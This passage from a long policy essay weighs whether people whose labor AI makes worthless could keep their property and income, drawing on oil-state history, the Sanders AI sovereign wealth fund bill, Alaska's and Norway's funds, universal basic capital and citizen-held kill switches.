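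Galen used Assadi's argument, and it had some effect even on a dictator, because Galen's listeners could imagine themselves as the next victims and the government needed them to fight and work. A human ruler with robot police would still have reason to care, since he would grow old and might have a disabled child, but an AI would have neither reason.

### Income from oil and income from AI

Oil states are a closer parallel than any conquest to an economy that doesn't need most people, because a few thousand workers can produce most of a government's revenue. Drago and Laine (2025) base a warning about AI on these states in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people pay taxes and generate profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, so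 it gains less from educating them.

According to *The Intelligence Curse*, AI would weaken both reasons more than oil does. Oil states still need human engineers, officials and soldiers, and they know the oil will run out one day. AI could replace those workers, and it would keep improving instead of running out. Schools, roads and honest courts would no longer pay for themselves, and a government that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind one that didn't. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to look like those of oil states.

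Scholars disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that since about 1980 oil-producing countries have been roughly 50% more likely than others to have autocratic governments. He reasons that oil lets a ruler tax little, spend freely and hide much of the money, so citizens have less cause to demand a say. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in a 2011 article, compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that oil and minerals had made them less democratic. In their view, a country with a weak government and little industry is likely to be both autocratic and dependent on oil, without either causing the other.

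Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross argued in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's finding that oil does not hold back democracy was true only until the 1970s. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalized the industry, and after that oil did hold back democracy. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on who receives the income. A government that owned its country's AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalization. One that struggled to tax foreign AI companies would have less to spend but would depend more on its voters.

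Democracies that were well established before they found oil have mostly stayed democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively democratic ones did not. Their main example is Norway, which had been a stable democracy for decades and later put its oil revenue into a public fund. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, another of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. A model summarized by Princeton University partly supports Drago and Laine, since regions with educated people and strong social ties before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse. However, the model also shows that a healthy economy can slide into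 dependence after a bad shock and struggle to escape it.

Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained desperately poor while the president's circle kept the money.

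Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference mainly to fear. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a serious rebellion and needed to win over the population. Drago and Laine doubt that this motive would survive advanced AI. A ruler who bought off his people could return to repression later, surveillance could expose a revolt before it began, and cheap armed drones could defeat one that did begin. Their objection is strong if the ruler fears only his own people, but weaker if foreign rivals might arm the opposition, as they did in Oman.

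In the Gulf monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are about an eighth of the population, and migrants do most of the work. Citizens get free education and health care, help with housing and often a well-paid government job that requires little work. Migrants can rarely become citizens, and most must leave if they lose their jobs and can't find new ones. Most citizens could stop working with little effect on these governments, but the economies would fail within weeks without the migrants. A group can therefore live very well without doing useful work, while people who do indispensable work get wages but no share of the oil.

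For the couple, the Gulf is more encouraging than any of the conquests. Ordinary Qataris own little of the oil industry directly and live on what their state chooses to give them. The state has been generous for half a century, partly because its citizens are few enough to support cheaply and useful to a royal family that might otherwise have no allies. But this arrangement is vulnerable because the ruler decides who counts as a citizen. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marrying Kuwaiti men. In the same year its emir suspended parliament, where elected members might have objected.

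### Rulers have always needed somebody

All of these rulers still needed somebody's labor. Tasmania's settlers relied on convicts, Georgia's cotton planters relied on slaves, the Bolsheviks relied on peasants, and the Gulf monarchies rely on migrants. These cases therefore show what can happen to people whose work has no value to a ruler who still needs other people's labor. They are not direct evidence about a ruler who needs nobody's. Under such a ruler, owners might do worse than the Cherokee, because no soldier, clerk or taxpayer could object on their behalf. They might also do as well as Qataris, because a very rich ruler could support them with a tiny share of his wealth.

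The cases also can't give a yearly risk of expropriation, because Assadi and his critics chose most of them for being dramatic. A fair sample would include many decades in which nobody took anything, so it would make the past look safer. But most of those decades would come from societies where owners were useful, armed or able to vote.

The closest of Assadi's stories to the choice an automated state might face is set in northern China around 1230, after the Mongols had conquered it. Some Mongol nobles told Ögedei, Genghis Khan's son and successor, that the region's farmers were useless and that he should clear them out and turn their land into pasture. Assadi credits the story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese biographies of Yelü Chucai, the adviser who talked Ögedei out of it. Yelü Chucai offered to raise 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and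 400,000 sacks of grain a year in taxes if the khan left the farmers alone. Ögedei let him try, and he raised the promised amounts. If machines had worked the fields, Ögedei could have had the silk and grain without keeping the farmers.

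## Proposals to give everyone capital, and how they could fail

People whose work had lost its value would need a different source of economic leverage from the one that saved Ögedei's farmers. Some politicians, economists and AI companies want to provide it by making everyone a part owner of the machines. Their plans differ mainly in what people could do if the payments stopped.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital they would give ordinary people. Philanthropy, in which the owners of the robots give money away, would give them the least. A universal basic income would give them slightly more, because they elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies.

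A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets and may pay out part of the return. It lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad, so the state would rely less on a global capital tax. Universal basic capital would give every citizen income-producing assets, often with limits on selling them. In the most extreme version, citizens would own particular machines and hold a "kill switch" that could stop or even destroy those machines.

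| Scheme | Who could stop the payments | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors or their heirs | Appeal to the donors |
| Basic income | The legislature, or whoever runs the payment system | Vote, sue |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same people, the fund's managers, and company boards | Vote, sue, press the fund to replace directors |
| Universal basic capital | Company boards, brokers, depositories, or a state that seizes shares | Vote as citizens and shareholders, sue, perhaps sell |
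| Capital with kill switches | Anyone who can take the machines or disable the switches | All of the above, and stop the machines |

Proposals lower in the table give people more ways to respond, but don't necessarily make them depend on fewer others. Shareholders, for example, depend on a company's board, which can withhold a dividend but can't cancel a basic income.

Trammell and Ho use the Industrial Revolution to explain why control might matter. Factories needed educated workers and brought them together in cities, which made it easier to strike for the vote. If owners no longer need workers, democracy could weaken, and a basic income might not survive if it did. But Trammell and Ho also think this view may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work earns little. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, other rich people's taxes fund the courts that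 make him comply, and this could in principle continue forever.

Even if control is valuable, the government could just give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho suggest three reasons it might not do this. People might save too little, a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't, and widespread ownership might protect everyone from the political power of the very rich. The last reason is the most relevant to the security of property. Someone who bought voting shares would pay the whole cost but share the protection with millions of others, so people would probably buy too few.

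### Half of the AI companies

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious current proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would impose a tax requiring any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI computing or advanced robotics to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of the company. A company with other lines of business would first have to split off its AI business. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and put representatives on the companies' boards.

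The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders proposes in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* to pay out 5% of the fund, or $350 billion, each year. Each of roughly 342 million Americans would get about $1,020. The retired couple would receive about $2,040, a tenth of their public pension. The fund would have to be about 20 times as large to pay every American $20,000 a year.

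The couple would also lose about half the value of their shares in the taxed companies, because each company would double its number of shares and give the new ones to the Treasury. If $20,000 of their index fund were invested in those companies, they would lose about $10,000 and recover it in about five years from their payments of $2,040 a year. A couple with $1 million in the same index fund would lose about $100,000 and receive the same payments.

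The payment is less certain than the press release suggests. The bill authorizes Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, minus costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law to spend it. Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending checks.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would not be allowed to sell its shares to make payouts, so it would presumably have to rely on dividends. If the companies paid dividends of 1%, as large American companies roughly do now, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 per person. To supply the full $350 billion, they would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year. But according to Zuckerman (2026), *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make a profit.

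Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the payments would still be poorer.

The bill protects the fund well against dilution. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so the fund would always own half. This would make issuing shares an expensive way to raise money. If new investors bought $10 billion of shares at a fair price, the free shares would shift $5 billion in value from the other private shareholders to the fund. Companies would probably borrow more and issue fewer shares.

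The bill has made little progress. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed one sponsor and no action since June, when the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee. Sanders was still pressing Congress to act in December, when he gave a speech calling AI a national emergency, as described in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

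### What the companies and Trump have offered

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about giving the government 5% of the company. Sam Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

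*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion, so 5% of the company would be worth $42.5 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that amount each year could send every American about $6 a year. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave up 5% of their shares, the annual payment would be about $100.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests that governments could pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He mentions universal capital accounts as another option but doesn't say how much each would hold.

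Anthropic's policy framework, published with the essay, proposes introducing these accounts early. They are its main proposal for when unemployment is still around 5%, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. For extreme unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as possibilities, though with less certainty about the right answers. Sanders's bill credits Anthropic with proposing a sovereign wealth fund, but the idea appeared in a list of policy ideas that Anthropic stressed did not necessarily represent its own position.

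President Donald Trump has praised public ownership without committing to a plan. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but none existed by June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). That month he told reporters that AI companies might give something back and that "the public will become very rich" (Fortune, 2026). In a TIME interview published in October, he ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

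His administration has also bought stakes in many other businesses. The Cato Institute counted 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. CBS News also reported in December that Trump was considering a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. The largest stake is about 10% of Intel, another chipmaker. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, enough for a single payment of about $175 to each American. But no law entitles anyone to a payment from these stakes.

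The United States already has a small version of universal basic capital. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, and the Treasury contributes $1,000 for each eligible child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and children generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years.

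### People outside the United States

Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States, about 4% of humanity, even though he argues that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity and writes in the bill that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity." If the fund divided $350 billion a year equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43. Foreign shareholders would also lose half their stake in the taxed businesses without receiving the payments that would partly compensate Americans.

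Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares the benefits of AI through trade, faster approval of medicines and help for developing countries. Members would coordinate support for people who lose their jobs. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, so a person in a poor country would have no claim to income from an American AI company.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes a way to give foreigners such a claim. Private companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, people anywhere in the world could buy shares in them, and states would strengthen international protection for investors. This would fit existing law better than a new global institution, and would give other countries a reason to want the leading project to succeed.

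But people would have to pay for their shares. If an adult with the average wealth of the world's poorer half, about $7,550, invested a tenth of it in these companies, a 5% annual return would yield about $38 a year. Governments could buy shares for citizens who had no savings, but the poorest governments could afford the fewest. Foreign owners would also depend on the American government to respect their ownership, even if AI gave it a decisive advantage over other countries. Bostrom's model would entitle them to a share of the profits, but it wouldn't by itself create a power strong enough to enforce that claim.

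RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes another approach, which an unnamed author proposed in a memo that Amodei and two of his colleagues had commented on. People whose data trained a model would own part of it, in proportion to what they contributed. Foreign writers could qualify as easily as Americans, but a farmer who had never published anything would get nothing, though he might need the income more.

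### Norway and Alaska

Norway built the best-known sovereign wealth fund from its oil revenue. Zuckerman puts it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Alaska's fund, which also comes from oil, is worth over $89 billion according to Sanders's summary. The table compares both with the fund in Sanders's bill.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of fund | over $2 trillion | over $89 billion | about $7 trillion |
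| Value per person | over $390,000 | about $120,000 | about $20,500 |
| Planned yearly withdrawal per person | about $11,700 | over $5,000 | about $1,020 |
| Cash paid to each person | none | $1,000 in 2025 | up to about $1,020 |

The figure for Norway's withdrawals assumes the government follows its guideline of spending about 3% of the fund a year. The money goes into the national budget, so Norwegians receive it as schools, hospitals and pensions. Trammell and Ho point out that this is closer to free public services than to a shared dividend.

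Norway's fund invests only abroad, which limits the government's power over businesses at home but makes Norway rely on other countries to respect its property. The European Union has frozen Russia's reserves for years. The United States could likewise freeze Norway's shares in American companies, and Norway would have few ways to retaliate.

Alaska's cash dividends show how a payment can shrink while the fund behind it remains intact. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment protects the principal, which the state may only invest, but lets politicians decide how to use the income. Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, for most of that time under a formula set by statute.

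By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars. The legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the statute transferred the money automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto.

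The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for one purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment had not exempted dividends from this rule. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year, weighing it against schools, police and other state spending, and the governor can veto it.

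Public support didn't restore the formula. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings for government spending. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay the full dividend, but the legislature usually approved less. According to Sanders's bill, each Alaskan received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The formula, which was still law, would have paid well over $3,000 in 2025.

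Alaskans weren't robbed as the Cherokee were. Much of the money withheld from the dividend paid for services they wanted, in a state without an income tax, and the dividend has survived for more than 40 years. But many Alaskans still had jobs when the state cut it, and a $1,000 cut would do far more harm to people with no other income. Sanders's payments would be just as exposed to cuts, because Congress would also have to approve them every year. A constitutional amendment that protected the payment as well as the principal would make cuts harder, though a future majority could still repeal the amendment.

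### When the government is the biggest shareholder

Critics of public ownership worry that it would give an already powerful government more power. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government should be a referee, and that a referee who owns part of some teams may favor them. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that giving the government a role in the boardroom could slow innovation. When Argentina's government took over private pension savings, it gained votes in dozens of companies.

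Police robots make this objection more serious. Under Sanders's bill, the commission could block any decision at the leading AI companies that needed a majority vote. Some of those companies might also supply the country's police and soldiers. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, which would limit what the government could order, but the government would also help choose the directors of the companies that trained the AI.

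Sanders tries to keep the commission independent. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four members could belong to one party. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. If the president could fire the commissioners at will, he could decide how they used half the votes at every leading AI company.

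Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public ownership in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. For them, the main question is whether the public will have any real say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticize the Trump administration for acting with little public discussion, but note that many European and Asian governments own parts of important companies. Without a public stake, the founders of the AI companies would still have great power, and voters couldn't remove them.

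The government can also pressure companies without owning them. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and within days Intel agreed to give the government a 10% stake. CBS News describes the White House as instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia in 2026, although the government owned no part of the company. Owning shares would give the government a formal right to choose directors, in addition to the power it already has.

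Nonvoting shares would give the public a claim on income without adding to the government's power. But the public would have no say if the founders stopped paying dividends.

People who live on AI profits may also not want to restrain AI companies. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* warns that taxpayers would depend on companies that build unpopular data centers and displace workers. Zuckerman suspects the companies may want a public fund partly because it could shield them from regulation and competition.

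People would find it hardest to vote against the companies' interests when they had no income besides the fund's payments. Suppose a safety rule reduced the companies' value and payments by a fifth. Someone with a good job who received $1,000 a year from the fund would lose $200 and might think the rule was worth it, but someone who lived on $20,000 a year from the fund would lose $4,000.

Sanders's bill would let the fund's board representatives put public safety ahead of profit. A fund that owned shares in thousands of companies around the world, as Norway's does, would also make people less dependent on AI companies. But it would gain less if nearly all the new wealth went to a few companies.

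Some critics also regard the tax as theft. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the plan an unconstitutional expropriation of AI companies. The owners would lose half of their property without compensation, and Guive Assadi's argument about precedent applies to them as it does to Alaskans. If Congress can take half of a company by statute, a later Congress might take the public's half and give it to its friends. But a fund for people without wages needs some way to acquire its first shares, and paying full price for $7 trillion of them would require enormous taxes or debt.

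### Shares that people can sell

Universal basic capital would make it harder for a government to take everything in one step, because the shares would belong to hundreds of millions of people. Sanders's $7 trillion, divided equally, would give each American about $20,500 of shares. But if people can sell their shares, they may do so when they need money. If 5% of the remaining owners sold all their shares each year and never bought them back, about a fifth of the original owners would still have shares after 30 years.

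Russia gave nearly all its citizens a privatization voucher in 1992, which they could sell immediately. Many sold theirs for a few dollars, while managers and dealers collected enough vouchers to gain control of companies. Prices were low partly because people had no reliable way to judge what a share would be worth. Ordinary owners would be at an even greater disadvantage if the buyers had superhuman AI.

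Congress restricted the sale of shares when it settled Native land claims in Alaska. Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, corporations owned by Alaska Natives received about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Most eligible people got 100 shares in a regional corporation, which they couldn't sell for 20 years. As the ban neared its end, many shareholders feared losing their land to outsiders. Congress then extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Alaska Natives have kept far more of this land than the Cherokee kept after allotment, when individual families could sell their plots.

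The ban also prevents a shareholder with a medical bill from raising cash from the shares, however much the corporation's land is worth. The 1971 distribution left out people born after the law took effect. They had to inherit shares or receive them as gifts unless a corporation voted to issue more. Universal basic capital would need new shares for every generation, and either the state would have to buy them or existing owners would have to accept a smaller stake.

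A ban on sales also wouldn't stop directors from transferring a company's best products to a firm of their own. Sanders's bill partly deals with this by taxing new AI companies once they grow large enough. Small shareholders could sue over a transfer, but only if they noticed it and the courts still worked.

### A kill switch in place of the strike

Workers today can stop production by staying at home. If robots did all the work, people could regain something like this power with kill switches that let them turn off their own machines. Trammell and Ho use the idea to show how far control over capital could go. They accept that kill switches may sound "cartoonish" and would carry immense risks if badly designed.

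However, a machine is easier to take than a worker's skill. Suppose the couple and their neighbors own machines that earn them $100 million a year. A ruler seizes the machines, the owners switch them all off, and his engineers need two years to get them working again. He receives nothing from the machines during those two years, just as he did before he seized them, and then he gets $100 million a year. By contrast, if he imprisoned striking workers, he still wouldn't have anyone willing to do their jobs.

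A switch that destroyed the machines would leave the ruler nothing to take. Using it would also leave the owners without an income, so the ruler might doubt that they would do it. If his aim was to weaken the owners, he might even be satisfied with the machines' destruction.

The switches would deter the ruler better if they could stop something he already depended on, such as power stations or chip factories. Suppose people controlled equipment that produced 5% of the country's output, and switching it off for two years would halt half the economy. The loss would equal a full year's output. Even if the ruler then took all the income from the captured equipment, he would need 20 years to recover the loss.

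But handing out switches for such equipment would be very dangerous. If each of 342 million Americans had a switch and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of using it by mistake or out of malice, there would be about 34,000 shutdowns a year. Although stopping a single delivery robot would do little harm, cutting off a hospital's power could kill people. Someone might threaten to cut the power unless paid, and a hostile state that learned to trigger all the switches at once could shut down the country.

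Owners could vote on shutdowns to reduce these risks. If 100 people shared control of a power station and 60 had to agree to stop it, one angry or careless owner couldn't shut it down alone. But a ruler could keep it running by bribing or frightening just 41 of them. A secret ballot would make it harder for him to punish those who voted to stop it, as long as he didn't control the software that counted the votes.

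He could also force individual owners to give up their switches. Police robots could visit thousands of homes at once, and the couple would probably hand over a password to avoid losing their house. Engineers could instead design a machine to stop unless its owners renewed their permission every month. It would stop if he killed them or cut off their communications, but they might still renew it out of fear.

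Whoever built or repaired the machines might not need the owners, because they could install a hidden way around the switch that most people couldn't find. An owner could test the switch by turning the machine off for a minute, but that wouldn't show whether it would work during a seizure.

New equipment could make even a perfect switch worthless. If machines lost 30% of their value each year, as Albrecht suggests advanced AI hardware might, people's existing machines would keep only about 17% of their value after five years. If the rest of the economy doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large by then. A law could require switches on all new machines, but inspectors would have to enforce it and legislators could repeal it, so people would still need political influence to keep the switches useful.

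Amodei suggests instead giving judges or a legal review panel the power to turn off autonomous weapons, and barring the government from using fully autonomous weapons against Americans or in law enforcement. An off switch for the weapons would protect the couple's house and pension as well as any machines they owned. But a small panel is easier to bribe or threaten than millions of owners, and a ruler who controlled the weapons might already be able to disable the switch. The ban would help more if it kept enough human police and soldiers in service to refuse an unlawful order.

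### Bargaining while people are still needed

People will have more power to demand any of these rights before machines replace them, because companies would still lose much of their production if workers stayed at home. AI companies also need land, electricity and local permission for data centers. According to Stan, TIME cited a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centers. Amodei sees public concern as part of a "window of opportunity" for new laws.

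The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, an essay by the people who developed the idea behind Sanders's tax, also urges politicians to act soon, warning that otherwise companies and officials may make corrupt private deals that leave the public with no control. Trammell and Ho similarly argue that technology will create more methods of sharing control of machines, even as politics may make those methods harder to adopt.

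The difficulty is that a promise won while people are strong has to last after they become weak. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied a similar problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a ruling elite faces a threat of revolution that may soon pass. People have little reason to believe a promise to share its wealth, because the elite can stop sharing once they are no longer dangerous. So the elite gives them the vote, which lets them set taxes and payments themselves even after the threat has passed.

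By this reasoning, workers should use their leverage to gain control rights, not only a promise of income. A basic income started next year would help people immediately, but a later legislature could cut it. If workers also gained a constitutional guarantee, seats on company boards and rules requiring human police, a government that wanted to cut the payments would have to overcome opposition from more people. Even the vote might not protect them forever. Workers and soldiers in the countries Acemoglu and Robinson studied remained useful long after they won it, so those cases don't show whether it would protect people whose labor had lost its value.

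Sweden's experience shows that even well-organized workers can gain company shares and then lose them. In 1976 Rudolf Meidner, an economist for the country's main trade union confederation, proposed that large companies each year issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds controlled by employees. Most Swedish workers belonged to unions, but employers fought the plan fiercely. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new center-right government abolished the funds soon after taking office in 1991.

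The funds had paid nothing directly to individual workers, so few people lost income when the funds ended. Alaska's dividend has lasted much longer, probably in part because every voter notices when it shrinks. A public AI fund would therefore be more likely to survive if it started paying people early, even in small amounts.

A public fund could also start with a small stake. If companies gave it 1% of their shares each year through new issues, it would own about 18% after 20 years. Existing owners would accept this more easily than losing half at once, and the government could change the plan as it learned more about AI's effects. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, stress that the nature, timing and size of those effects are highly uncertain. But if machines replaced most workers within five years, the fund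 would own only about 5% when people lost their bargaining power, and the companies might then refuse to hand over the rest.

The couple have already retired, so they have no labor to withdraw. They would have to rely on younger workers to bargain for terms that also covered people who had stopped working. Those workers have a selfish reason to do it, since they may soon be in the same position.
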